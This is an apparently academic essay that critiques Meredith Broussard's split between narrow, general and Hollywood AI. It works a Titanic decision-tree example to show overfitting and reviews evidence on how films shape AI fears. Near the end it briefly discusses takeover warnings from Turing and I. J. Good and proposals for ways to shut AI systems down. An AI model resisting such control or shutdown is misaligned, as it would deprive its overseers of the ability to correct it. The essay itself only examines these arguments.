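# Meredith Broussard's distinction between narrow AI, general AI and Hollywood AI

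## What does Broussard mean by narrow, general and Hollywood AI?

Meredith Broussard, a data journalist at New York University, argues that people confuse existing artificial intelligence software with the thinking machines of film and science fiction. This existing software is narrow AI, built for a particular task. General AI would have the breadth of a human mind, and Broussard says it does not exist. She made this case in *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018), a book for general readers, and has since repeated it in Congress and in interviews. Her wording has shifted over time in ways that change the meaning of the distinction.

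Broussard (2021) described starting out as a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Labs and the MIT Media Lab in written testimony to a task force of the US House of Representatives. In her doctoral thesis, *Investigating AI*, Broussard (2025) writes that she worked on AI in the 1990s, left the industry for journalism around 2000, and in 2013 took one of the first tenure-track university posts in data journalism.

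Broussard's 2018 book criticizes what she named technochauvinism, the assumption that technological solutions are superior to others. She argues for choosing the right tool for the job, which may be a computer or a book that a child reads on a parent's lap. The book example draws on her reporting, for which she built software to find out whether Philadelphia's public schools owned the textbooks their pupils needed for the state's standardized tests. She came away thinking that books were cheap, effective and neglected. The distinction between kinds of AI supports her larger argument, because people who picture a mind inside the computer will trust it with decisions it is bad at. Heath (2021) makes the same connection in *Meredith Broussard, Artificial Unintelligence*, a review of the book, saying that everyday speech encourages magical thinking about what computers can do because it uses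 one word for both imagined and real AI.

### The wording in 2018, 2021 and 2023

The introduction to the 2018 book, which the thesis reprints, has only two categories. "General AI is the Hollywood version," Broussard wrote. It is the kind that would power a robot butler, might become sentient and take over the government, or could give us a real Terminator. She described narrow AI as "purely mathematical", less exciting, and surprisingly effective. She also called general AI "what we want, what we hope for, and what we imagine", and narrow AI "what we have".

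These two descriptions of general AI do not quite match. One includes the Terminator, but when Broussard calls general AI the thing people want, she excludes the evil robots in a parenthesis. A reader of the introduction could therefore think of general AI as either a very capable helper or a menace, and the text does not make clear which is meant.

By October 2021, Broussard no longer described general AI as something people hope for. In testimony submitted for the House Committee on Financial Services hearing *Beyond I, Robot* (2021), she still called narrow AI "what we have", but she now called general AI "the Hollywood sci-fi version" and "entirely imaginary". She listed it beside the robot apocalypse and the Singularity (the idea that machines will one day design ever more capable successors and leave humans behind) and told the members that they did not need to prepare for it.

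That is a stronger claim than the one in the book, which is only that we do not have general AI. Saying that we do not need to prepare for it is a forecast. She made it because she wanted lawmakers to look at harms already under way, such as those from mortgage-approval algorithms. In an investigation by the news outlet The Markup, these algorithms turned down applicants of color 40 to 80 percent more often than white applicants. But the case for regulating mortgage software does not depend on the forecast, because the software does the same damage whether general AI is ten years off or impossible.

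In a 2023 interview with the reporter Lam Thuy Vo, Broussard dropped the term "general AI". She said that people confuse "real" AI with Hollywood AI, and that AI is "just math" (Vo's *An AI Diagnosed Her with Breast Cancer* gives the whole conversation). As an example, she described running her own mammograms through an open-source detection program after treatment for breast cancer. The program worked, in that it circled a suspicious spot on one image and returned a number from zero to one. Broussard realized that she had been expecting, if not the Terminator, at least something like a doctor's diagnosis based on her whole medical record.

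I take the change from "narrow against general" to "real against Hollywood" to be more than a change of label.

 

The 2018 wording sorts systems by how many tasks they can do, and the 2023 wording sorts them by whether they exist. A sufficiently versatile machine could make the 2018 wording out of date, but no machine could do the same to the 2023 wording, because anything an engineer builds counts as real AI, however broad its abilities.

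### AlphaGo

The book's main example of narrow AI is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go has simple, fixed rules but far too many possible positions for a computer to check them all. *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) recounts that shortly before the match, computer scientists thought such a win was at least a decade away. Yet AlphaGo could not play chess or the quiz show Jeopardy even at a basic level. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* uses this limit to make the same point as Broussard.

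Broussard also stresses that AlphaGo trained on games people had played, so its victories depended, in Heath's summary, on millions of hours of human labor. Those games explain only part of its strength, because AlphaGo also played millions of games against itself and adjusted to the results.

"AlphaGo is not an intelligent machine," Broussard wrote. "It has no consciousness." Krašovec, who teaches at the University of Ljubljana, has raised the most serious scholarly objection to her distinction. He calls this reasoning a non sequitur because a thing can lack awareness and still be intelligent. He defines intelligence as the ability to make autonomous decisions that respond effectively to an environment, and by that definition AlphaGo is intelligent.

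Krašovec denies that older programs were intelligent because they applied preset rules, so his definition of intelligence depends on how they work rather than how well they perform. Yet he objects when critics do much the same by dismissing AlphaGo as mere statistics. He also accuses those critics of changing their standard, since Go stopped counting as a test of intuition once a machine had won at it. He does not prove this of Broussard, because he cites nothing from her before the match. Neither argument is needed to see that whether AlphaGo is conscious and whether it is intelligent are separate questions. Broussard did not need to answer either question to show that AlphaGo is narrow, because it plays only one game.

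### Four properties in one picture

The same problem runs through the whole contrast. The Hollywood picture of general AI combines at least four properties:

- breadth of ability, meaning competence across many unrelated tasks;
- consciousness, meaning that there is some inner experience;
- goals of its own, beyond the ones people give it;
- hostility toward humans.

The Terminator of popular imagination is broadly capable, conscious and hostile, and it has desires of its own. Broad capability doesn't imply the other three. Broussard's robot butler has to cook, clean and answer the door, which it can do without feelings or ambitions. Consciousness and desires don't imply broad capability either, since a dog is presumably conscious and certainly wants things, but nobody would call it a general intelligence on the human scale. A machine can also do harm without being hostile, as Broussard's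 mortgage example shows.

Readers of the book have accepted all the traits that Broussard groups under general AI. Heath describes general AI as computers with humanlike thought and emotional reactions. A review of *Artificial Unintelligence* in an American Library Association journal equates it with sentient robots and conscious machines. Aggarwal (2019), in *Book Review*, writes that machines will never be intelligent in the sense of having "consciousness, sentience, common sense or imagination". Common sense is the odd one out in this list because an examiner can test for it, unlike sentience, by setting problems.

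Calling AI "just math" does not separate narrow from general AI either. Any program that runs on a digital computer is mathematical, so a general AI that ran on one would be too. Krašovec compares this to Lee Sedol, whose brain fired billions of neurons during the match, though no one concludes that his play was only neurochemistry. Broussard admits that the term "machine learning" (fitting a mathematical model to data so that it can make predictions) still makes her suspect that there is somebody inside the machine. The phrase "just math" is useful for correcting that suspicion, but not for judging how much the machine can do.

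Breadth by itself seems to be a matter of degree. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence", concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, only more or less so. His *Who coined the term “AGI”?* separates how general an intelligence is from its degree of intelligence. AlphaGo would then score very high on degree and very low on generality. A division into narrow and general AI has no obvious place for a system that does several hundred things fairly well. Aggarwal, who accepts Broussard's distinction, remarks that technical readers may feel the lack of any discussion of transfer learning, in which a model reuses what it learned on one task to help with another. She means this as a mild complaint about simplification, but the omission also affects the distinction itself, because transfer is one of the ways a system becomes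 less narrow.

### Where the terms came from

"Narrow AI" is a standard term that Broussard did not coin. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used it as the opposite of "strong AI". Goertzel wanted a word for breadth, and he disliked Kurzweil's pairing partly because the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind.

Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on general AI with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative because narrow AI "is also real AI in its own sense", as he later told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Two decades later Broussard was using "real AI" to mean narrow AI, although Goertzel's circle had first used it to mean general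 AI.

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" before Legg, in a 1997 paper on future weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant systems that could reason with general knowledge and replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. He specified that they need not be conscious, so the earliest known definition of AGI does not require the property that Broussard and her reviewers rely on most.

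### Did computer scientists give up, and is general AI the same as GOFAI?

In the introduction, Broussard claims that computer scientists gave up on general AI in the 1990s. There was certainly a retreat. *Between the Booms*, a history of the field's lean years in Communications of the ACM, quotes Rodney Brooks, the robot builder who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, complaining of "a retreat into specialized subproblems". Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999.

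The date is doubtful, however. Textbooks had already dropped the dream of humanlike machines by the late 1970s and early 1980s, according to *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, from the same Communications of the ACM series. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook gave the field's aims as making computers more useful and understanding the principles behind intelligence.

"Gave up" is also too strong. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that when he helped to organize a first workshop on AGI in 2006, he found many researchers who had ambitions and even projects in the area but had kept quiet for fear of their reputations. Goertzel was not neutral, since he hoped to attract money and collaborators for his own work. Still, the workshop led to a conference in 2008 and one every year after that, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that researchers had given up. By 2018 the claim was also out of date,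 because Shane Legg, who had named AGI and believed in it, had co-founded DeepMind, the company that made AlphaGo, Broussard's own example of narrow AI.

Broussard also says, mistakenly, that general AI "is now called Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence", or GOFAI. That label, usually credited to the philosopher John Haugeland in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), refers to a method in which programmers write down symbols and explicit rules, and the computer uses the rules to manipulate the symbols. General AI is a goal, which people have pursued both with hand-written rules, as in Cyc, a vast project of the 1980s to encode background knowledge, and with machine learning. Each method has also served narrow purposes. Broussard may have merged the two ideas because many of the researchers who first hoped for humanlike machines worked with symbols, and both the hope and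 the method later went out of fashion.

Her own software is the clearest counterexample. The Philadelphia textbook project ran on what she calls a Story Discovery Engine, a variation on the expert system, in which programmers encode specialists' knowledge as rules so that a program can answer questions as a specialist would. Promoters once expected such systems to replace doctors and lawyers, but human knowledge would not fit into a simple set of rules. Broussard kept the design but dropped the requirement that the machine reach a conclusion. For a second version, Bailiwick, she interviewed leading campaign-finance reporters about the kinds of stories they wrote most often, then joined several sets of campaign data to make the material for such stories easy to see. By January 2017 Bailiwick held 94.2 million records, and a reporter still had to decide whether any of them were news.

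In the book's introduction, Broussard describes the Philadelphia software, a program for finding missing textbooks, as a new use of "old-school artificial intelligence". GOFAI (good old-fashioned AI) is therefore not another name for general AI, since a program that finds textbooks is not close to general AI.

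## What does the Titanic exercise show about machine learning?

In chapter 7 of her 2018 book, Broussard writes a small Python program that predicts which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic in April 1912. Her aim is to show readers that machine learning is only mathematics. In her thesis, she calls such exercises computational "adventures", meant to explain a technical subject by taking the reader through it. According to a New York University press release carried by Newswise, the program was 97 percent accurate, and the fare a passenger paid mattered most to survival. Simple arithmetic shows that both results are probably misleading.

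Her variables and results closely match those in DataCamp's *Kaggle Python Tutorial on Machine Learning*, an online course for beginners, so she very probably followed it. The course uses passenger data from Kaggle, a website that runs data-science competitions.

### From passenger list to decision tree

The tutorial begins with two tables. The training table lists 891 passengers and has 12 columns, including name, class, sex, age, fare and whether the passenger survived. The second table lists 418 other passengers and has no survival column. To test a model on those 418, a learner has to upload predictions to Kaggle, which keeps the answers and returns a score.

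The data then need cleaning. The software works on numbers, so "male" becomes 0 and "female" becomes 1. The training table lacks an age for 177 passengers, and the tutorial fills every gap with the median of the known ages, 28. James Moran, a third-class passenger of unknown age, therefore becomes 28, and the program treats this invented age like a recorded one. Aggarwal quotes Broussard as acknowledging that "sometimes we have to make things up to make the functions run smoothly".

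Next, the programmer chooses the features, which are the columns the model may use. The tutorial's first model uses class, sex, age and fare, but not names, ticket numbers or cabins.

One line of code then fits the model by building a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about a passenger. The algorithm starts with all 891 passengers in one group and tries every available question, such as whether the passenger is female or whether the fare was below a certain amount. It keeps the question that best separates survivors from the dead, uses it to split the group, and repeats the search inside each new group. For a new passenger, the program follows the questions down to a final group and predicts whatever happened to most of the people in it.

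### One split by hand

To compare questions, the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed a group is. The usual one is Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each outcome's share. A group in which everyone survived has an impurity of 0, and a group split evenly between survivors and dead has 0.5. Gini impurity is also the probability that two passengers picked at random from the group, with the first put back before the second is picked, had different fates.

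Of the 891 passengers, 342 survived and 549 died, so the impurity at the start is

1 − (342/891)² − (549/891)² ≈ 0.473.

Splitting the passengers by sex gives two groups that are each less mixed:

| Group | Passengers | Survived | Died | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 314 | 233 | 81 | 0.383 |
| Men | 577 | 109 | 468 | 0.306 |
| Everyone | 891 | 342 | 549 | 0.473 |

The impurity after the split is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

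(314/891 × 0.383) + (577/891 × 0.306) ≈ 0.333.

The question about sex therefore lowers the impurity by 0.140, from 0.473 to 0.333. Separating third class from the other two classes would lower it only to about 0.424. Sex is the better first question, so the algorithm puts it at the top of the tree.

Nothing in this calculation refers to ships, cold water or lifeboats. The algorithm would build the same tree if the same numbers described seeds that did or did not sprout. Broussard wants her readers to notice this, and working the split by hand makes it easy to see.

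A decision tree that splits passengers only by sex, predicting that all the women lived and all the men died, is right for 701 of the 891 passengers, or about 79 percent. Predicting that everyone died is right for 62 percent. A claim of 97 percent accuracy is best judged against these two figures.

### Where the 97 percent came from

DataCamp's code scores the tree on the same 891 passengers used to build it. In one user's saved run of the relevant chapter, *Predicting with decision trees*, the tree scored 0.9776, or 871 of the 891 passengers, with fare as the most important feature. Broussard's published result is the same if she dropped the decimals. The press release does not specify which passengers she tested the model on, so the match is strong but circumstantial evidence that she also used the passengers the tree was built from.

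We can learn very little about this tree from its score on the training passengers, because the tutorial sets no limit on how far it can grow. The algorithm keeps splitting until each final group contains only survivors or only dead, or until the passengers left in it have the same class, sex, age and fare. The tree cannot tell such identical passengers apart, so it has to get some of them wrong. All 20 of its errors must be of this kind. Some probably occurred because the cleaning step gave the same age to 177 people.

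The remaining 2 percent reflects how many passengers look identical in four columns, and has little to do with how predictable people are. When the tutorial adds three columns about family members aboard, one of which is the sum of the other two plus one, a new unlimited tree gets 873 right. Adding each passenger's serial number would make every passenger unique and raise the score to 100 percent, but the tree would be no better at predicting the fate of anyone new.

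This problem is called overfitting. A model matches its training data so closely that it picks up accidental patterns as well as real ones, and the accidental ones do not recur in new cases. The standard protection is to fit the model without some of the cases, then score it only on those. DataCamp warns learners that their first tree is probably overfitted. It invites them to compare the tree's Kaggle score with that of the rule based on sex alone, and clearly expects the rule to score higher. The course then builds a second tree with more features but tighter limits, at most ten questions deep and with no splitting of groups smaller than five. In DataCamp's saved run, this tree's score on the training passengers drops to 90.6 percent, but the course tells learners that it predicts better on Kaggle. The course gives no Kaggle percentages, so it does not show how far the first tree falls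 short of 97 percent on new passengers.

Accuracy can fall very sharply when a testing error is corrected. Princeton University's *Predicting hits* describes a published model for predicting hit songs whose creators added synthetic examples to their data before splitting it into training and test sets. As a result, the two sets contained very similar songs. When the Princeton researchers corrected the error and tested the models on the original data, accuracy was little better than random.

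The press release presented the 97 percent figure as a demonstration of AI's power as well as its shortcomings. If Broussard took the figure from the training passengers, it doesn't demonstrate that power. She wanted to show that AI is overrated, but she probably gave this model too much credit. A score from passengers left out of the training data would have supported her argument better, because it would have shown readers how easily a program can seem more capable than it is.

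### Why fare came out on top

The claim about fares has a similar weakness. The software calculates a feature's importance by adding up the impurity that questions about that feature remove, giving more weight to questions that sort more passengers. It then scales the results to sum to 1. In DataCamp's run, fare scored 0.329, sex 0.313, age 0.232 and class 0.127.

The tree can split on sex only once, because the first split puts all the women in one branch and all the men in the other. Sex's entire score of 0.313 therefore comes from the single split worked out above. Fare takes more than two hundred different values in the training table, so the algorithm can split on it at a new point in group after group, even in groups of two or three people. If one man in such a group paid slightly more than the others and happened to live, a split between the fares will separate him and add to fare's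 score.

Impurity-based importance therefore favors features with many distinct values. The documentation for scikit-learn, the library that the tutorial uses, demonstrates the problem by adding a column of random numbers to the Titanic data. The column ranks among the most important features in a model made of many trees.

DataCamp's own course undermines the result too. Its last exercise compares the limited tree with a random forest, in which 100 trees vote on each prediction. The correct answer is that sex is the most important feature in both. Fare ranks first only in the tree that overfits.

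Money did matter on the Titanic. A first-class woman was about twice as likely to survive as a third-class woman, and a first-class man nearly three times as likely as a third-class man. Fare and class overlap because first-class tickets cost more, so the tree splits the importance of wealth between them. Broussard seems to have settled on class in a keynote at a software conference the following year. Sourcegraph's *Strange Loop 2019* (2019), a write-up of the talk, names passenger class as the value that matters most. Her social point depends only on richer passengers having had better chances, which the survival rates show without the tree.

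### The two jumps and the price of insurance

Broussard takes one lesson from two first-class passengers, friends named Jack and Milton. In Sourcegraph's account of the talk, both helped load the lifeboats and stayed behind until their only hope was to jump and swim. Milton jumped first, dropped straight down beside the ship and died. Jack leapt as far out as he could and lived. The table has no column for how they jumped, and Broussard concludes that "human beings are not and never will be statistics", so no statistical prediction can be 100 percent accurate.

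This is a sound warning about predicting people's fates, but the story shows a gap in the data more than a limit of mathematics. The length of a jump can be measured, but nobody recorded it. An overgrown decision tree might still classify both men correctly without that measurement, since a difference in age or fare would be enough to send them down different branches. The prediction would then be right for a reason unrelated to why Jack lived. An accuracy score cannot reveal this failure, which makes it more troubling than an occasional wrong answer.

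The other lesson concerns insurance. An insurer that sells cover for boat trips would like to charge more to people who are more likely to die. Based on the Titanic data, it would charge third-class passengers more than first-class ones. In a passage that Newswise quotes, Broussard calls this absurd because "we shouldn't penalize people for not being rich enough to travel first class". She argues that pricing algorithms built on the world as it is will charge women, poor people and minorities more.

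The table doesn't show why class mattered, and Broussard's explanation has varied. According to Sourcegraph, she told the 2019 audience that second- and third-class passengers were behind locked gates until first class reached the boats. The British inquiry of 1912 rejected the charge that the crew had held third-class passengers back. ALCTS's *Meredith Broussard on Artificial Unintelligence*, a report by an American librarians' association on one of her talks, gives a milder version in which first-class passengers had access to the lifeboats first. In both versions, the poorer passengers died because of how other people had arranged the ship and the evacuation, so an insurer who charged them more would be making them pay for that arrangement.

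This argument would hold even if the model were more than 97 percent accurate, because the better a model predicts who will die, the more closely the premiums will reflect the injustice. It would also hold without machine learning, since a clerk could set the same prices by hand from a list of survival rates by class, but machine learning makes the practice cheaper and harder to notice. Lenders can use the same technique. Boston University's course notes *Decision Trees and Random Forests* teach it with the example of a loan officer predicting who will default.

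However, the Titanic data do not fit every part of Broussard's warning. In the training data, 81 percent of the men died, compared with 26 percent of the women, so an insurer who relied on these figures would charge men far more. Which groups a model penalizes depends on the data, but judging whether the penalty is fair requires more than the data.

### Does arithmetic have to stay narrow?

Every step from the passenger table to the prediction consists of counting, squaring, adding and comparing. None of these steps requires awareness, and a reader who has worked through one split has no reason to imagine a mind behind the rest. The exercise shows that a machine can "learn" in the technical sense without understanding anything.

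In her 2019 talk, Broussard used a definition from Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University: a machine learns if its performance at some task reliably improves with experience. For the Titanic model, the task is predicting survival, performance is the share of correct predictions, and the experience is 891 rows of data. Sourcegraph's summary adds that this kind of learning does not imply intelligence. That is true, but it leaves open whether a machine that learns this way could also be intelligent, or could learn a much broader task.

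Broussard's description of narrow AI as "purely mathematical" suggests that AI is narrow because it is math. But the Titanic model is narrow because it takes in four numbers about a passenger and returns a 1 or a 0. It could not do anything else, however its creators had built it. A general AI running on a computer would be mathematical too. To conclude that AI must stay narrow because it is math, Broussard needs the further premise that there is something this kind of math cannot do.

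Heath reads the book as arguing that programming, because it is entirely mathematical, suits quantitative analysis better than social issues or problems that require adaptability. But this reasoning is circular unless there is some reason why mathematics cannot produce adaptable behavior.

The computer scientist Erik Larson offers such a reason in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He argues that machine learning is only induction, which means finding patterns in past cases and extending them to new ones. In his view, understanding also requires other kinds of inference, above all abduction, which means inferring a likely explanation for a puzzling fact. He concludes that researchers should be more skeptical than they usually are about machine learning as a route to general AI.

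The Titanic tree illustrates his argument. Data on ten times as many passengers would make its survival rates more precise, but the tree would still contain only survival rates. A person looking at the same table might guess that there were too few lifeboats, and that women and the rich got to them first. That guess would help the person predict who would survive on a ship with enough boats for everyone, while the tree would still predict death for most third-class men.

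The reply to Larson is that "induction" describes how engineers fit a model and doesn't determine what the model can do afterward. A decision tree can only split its columns into ranges, so it could never contain an explanation. Other models are far more flexible, and their training data may include explanations, arguments and worked solutions. Fitting such a model might produce a procedure for finding explanations, even though each step of the fitting is as mechanical as splitting the Titanic passengers by sex. Larson could answer that reproducing familiar explanations is not the same as finding new ones. That is a fair point, but it turns his premise into a prediction about how large models will perform on unfamiliar problems, and a decision tree with four inputs is not evidence for or against that prediction.

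## How far does film shape what people expect and fear from AI?

Broussard's contrast between real and Hollywood AI rests on two claims about culture. The first is that films shape what the public expects from AI, and the second is that they also influence the people who build it. In a passage of her 2018 book that her thesis reprints, she writes that images from movies, television and books shape much of what people "dream about making in tech", and that most computer scientists know science fiction well. Both claims are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker than her confidence suggests.

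### Minsky and HAL

Broussard's history of the people who built AI centers on Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory. He helped write the grant proposal that introduced the term "artificial intelligence", which the linguist Emily Bender (2026) describes as a marketing term from the start. In "People Problems", Chapter 6 of her book, Broussard covers Minsky and the 1960s counterculture to show how particular people's dreams shaped science, business talk and even the law of the internet. Audiences at her talks asked more about this chapter than any other.

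Minsky advised the director Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, turns on the crew. Machines with wills of their own were a fairly recent theme in fiction. Michigan Public (2023) points out that H. G. Wells and Jules Verne invented plenty of devices without considering that the devices might want something. But the robots revolt in *R.U.R.*, the 1920 Czech play that gave us the word "robot".

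Minsky gave his account in 2011, in Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*. Kubrick first came to ask about computer graphics, but decided that human animators did better work and became interested in AI. He revealed little of the plot and mainly asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky replied that their voices would be very good, but that he doubted they would understand very well what they were saying.

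In this account the ideas travel from the laboratory to the film studio, which is the reverse of what Broussard needs. Kubrick also put a much more capable machine on screen than Minsky says he predicted, since HAL understands conversation perfectly and even reads lips. (Minsky was recalling a conversation more than forty years old, and he already knew how his forecast had turned out.)

There is some evidence that science fiction has also influenced research. Minsky said that a 1942 robot story by Isaac Asimov had set him thinking about how minds work. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by the psychologists Appel, Krause and colleagues, mentions virtual-reality researchers who took research questions from cyberpunk novels. But the psychologists acknowledge that the evidence for science fiction's influence on real inventions is mostly anecdotal. Nobody seems to have measured how much of AI research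 would have gone differently without it.

In *AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi go further than Broussard. They trace today's debates to the science fiction of the 1990s, above all to Vernor Vinge, who wrote novels and essays about the Singularity. They write that many of the people who built and funded generative AI "bought heavily into this mythology" and planned their businesses around it. Their evidence for this comes entirely from other writers' histories of the industry. If Farrell and Shalizi are right, fiction helps explain why companies are pursuing general AI at all.

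### The mammogram experiment

Broussard uses her own experience to support the first part of the claim, about expectations. During her treatment for breast cancer, she found a note in her medical chart that an AI had read her scan. The hospital had not told her it would use one. She could not find out whose program it was, how well it worked or what it had found, as she explained in Marketplace's *Would you trust a cancer screening by artificial intelligence* (2024).

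After her mastectomy, Broussard ran her scans through an open-source detector and reported the result in *More Than a Glitch* (2023). She already knew that the scans showed cancer, as she says in the interview *Bias in Healthcare AI*, so she was testing whether the program would find it. It did, but she had expected a diagnosis like a doctor's, and the program returned a circle and a score. She told Vo that the score was not a percentage chance of malignancy and that it came without a sentence of explanation.

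One patient's scans, all known to show cancer, are not enough to measure how often a program misses tumors or flags healthy tissue. This is more a limitation than a fault, because Broussard was mainly writing about the state of the art.

The experiment is weaker evidence about film. Broussard says she was not expecting the Terminator or a robot doctor from *The Jetsons*. Her expectation of a report could have come from the hospital. Radiologists "read" scans and write reports, so a patient who saw a note that an AI "read" a scan might have expected a report too, even without ever having seen a science fiction film. The experiment does show that a person can know how AI works and still expect too much of it, because Broussard had built AI software herself.

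### What studies of the public have found

The best-known survey is by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*. They questioned 1,078 people in an online panel, weighted to represent the UK population. Of the 622 who described AI in their own words, 25 percent mentioned robots. Everyone who had heard of AI then judged eight short statements, four of them hopes and four of them fears, which Cave and Dihal had drawn from earlier work on stories about intelligent machines. Of the fears, these two bear most directly on Broussard's claim:

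| Fear | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely | Thought it unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence (machines replace people in jobs and relationships) | 55% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Uprising (computers become more powerful than people) | 44% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

The statement behind the Uprising figures was only that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". It does not mention rebellion, and somebody could agree with it after reading about chess programs, so the figures may not reflect Hollywood's influence. Only 14 people mentioned fiction when describing AI, six of them naming the film *AI: Artificial Intelligence* and two *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues say that this is too few to support a conclusion. Their survey therefore shows a resemblance between public fears and film plots, but does not establish where the fears came from.

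Some fears don't much resemble film plots. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) identified 86 distinct fears in a sample of the US public. One participant worried that companies would prefer AI to human employees because it needs no health insurance or time off.

People who watch more science fiction think differently about AI, according to Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), who used a nationally representative panel in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. This association doesn't show that films change people's views, since people who already find AI exciting or alarming may choose such films.

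In the study closest to Broussard's claim, *Envisioning AI futures* (July 2026), Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half of them before ChatGPT came out and half after. None studied a technical subject, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and asked separately what they thought would happen. The separate question matters because a person can picture a robot war in detail without expecting one.

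Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted. Eight said that it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight referred to it anyway. One student, who knew the plot only secondhand, said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Students described bad futures easily and often named a film, while their good futures tended to be vague or limited to smart homes and robots that wash the dishes. When asked what they expected, though, most treated the films as exaggerations with some truth in them and put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Those interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on film and more on their own use of AI.

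These interviews are good evidence that people use images from film when they talk about AI. They are weaker evidence that film changes what people expect, because the interviews had no comparison group and people are unreliable judges of what has influenced them. The sample was also small, young and educated.

Only an experiment can settle whether films cause people's views of robots to change, and the one by Appel and colleagues was small. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot & Frank*, about an aging jewel thief and his care robot, or a film of similar length and popularity with no robots in it. Those who saw the robot film rated their idea of what such robots do as clearer, by about one point on a five-point scale, and the difference was still there two weeks later. The two groups differed little in their willingness to use a care robot, by 0.16 of a point at first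 and 0.12 later, and chance could easily explain gaps that small.

Appel and colleagues emphasize an indirect effect of the film. Students with a clearer idea of robots tended to feel that robots fit their principles, and those who felt this tended to be more willing to use them. But the researchers randomized only the film, so both of these relationships are correlations. The experiment does establish a modest influence, since one friendly film made students feel that they understood care robots better, whether or not they did. We can't infer from this how *The Terminator* affects its viewers.

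### Extinction warnings and present harms

Broussard writes in the thesis that she goes out of her way to explain that AI is "not an existential threat, merely another technology". She is complaining about a machine-written summary of her 2018 book that presented technology as a threat to our lives. To support her claim, she quotes her own explanation of how software recommends songs, a process that "shouldn't make anyone think that the machines are going to rise up". That is true of song recommendations, but it gives no reason to draw the same conclusion about every other system.

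In 2023, Vo asked Broussard about a one-sentence letter in which some 350 leaders in technology and AI had warned of human extinction. Broussard talked about people whom AI was already harming, and did not argue that the letter was wrong. Drawing on an investigation by Wired and Lighthouse Reports, she said that a Rotterdam algorithm meant to detect welfare fraud only picked out recent immigrants and restricted their benefits. She also named racially biased recidivism algorithms, which predict whether a defendant will offend again, and health sensors that work less well on darker skin. These harms are strong reasons to regulate such systems now, but they aren't evidence for or against the letter's warning.

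She also suspects the motives of the people who sell AI. She told Vo that portraying technology as mysterious and powerful is a way to get customers to spend more on it. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, is similarly suspicious of the company chiefs who called for a slowdown that September. He thinks they talk of catastrophe to hide their reluctance to regulate themselves. He argues that if Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks AI companies must slow down, his own company can go first.

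That is a fair challenge to Amodei's sincerity, but his warning could be accurate even if he is insincere. Barrett does not dismiss the danger. He wants rules against cyberattacks, disinformation and fraud partly as practice for designing ways to shut AI systems down if that becomes necessary. Broussard's description of AI as "merely another technology" gives little reason to prepare for such a shutdown.

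Farrell and Shalizi offer a different reason to look at the present. They consider it a category error to treat large models as if they were becoming agents with their own motives. In their view, a large language model connects its users with the many people who wrote its training text, much as a market or a bureaucracy connects strangers. On this view, the question to study is how such systems change the way people deal with one another. They accept that AI may be very important, though not in the way the myths predict.

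This advice would matter more if fear of extinction crowded out concern about everyday harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that idea in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more in any case. This is evidence that media can influence people's fears rather than merely resemble them, but the experiments tested news headlines, not films. They also measured worry, and people can worry more about one thing without worrying less about another. A congressional committee's time is limited, so hearings on the Singularity leave less time for mortgage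 software.

Broussard's emphasis may still be the better tactic. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most power to mobilize them, while those about existential risk ranked last in every demographic group.

### Warnings that did not come from Hollywood

An idea can begin in fiction and still be right. Jules Verne wrote about a voyage to the Moon a century before anyone made one. But knowing that an idea came from fiction should weaken the feeling that it is likely because it is easy to picture. Films need conflict to keep an audience, as several of the Budapest students remarked, so the futures people can picture best are biased towards conflict.

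The warnings are also older than the films Broussard has in mind. The mathematician Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued more fully in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

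Turing referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 satirical novel about evolving machines. Good advised Kubrick on *2001* and thought science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. But one can examine the premises of Good's argument without mentioning a film. The argument fails, for instance, if each improvement is so much harder than the last that progress stalls. Good also made it almost thirty years before the novels and essays to which Farrell and Shalizi trace the debate.

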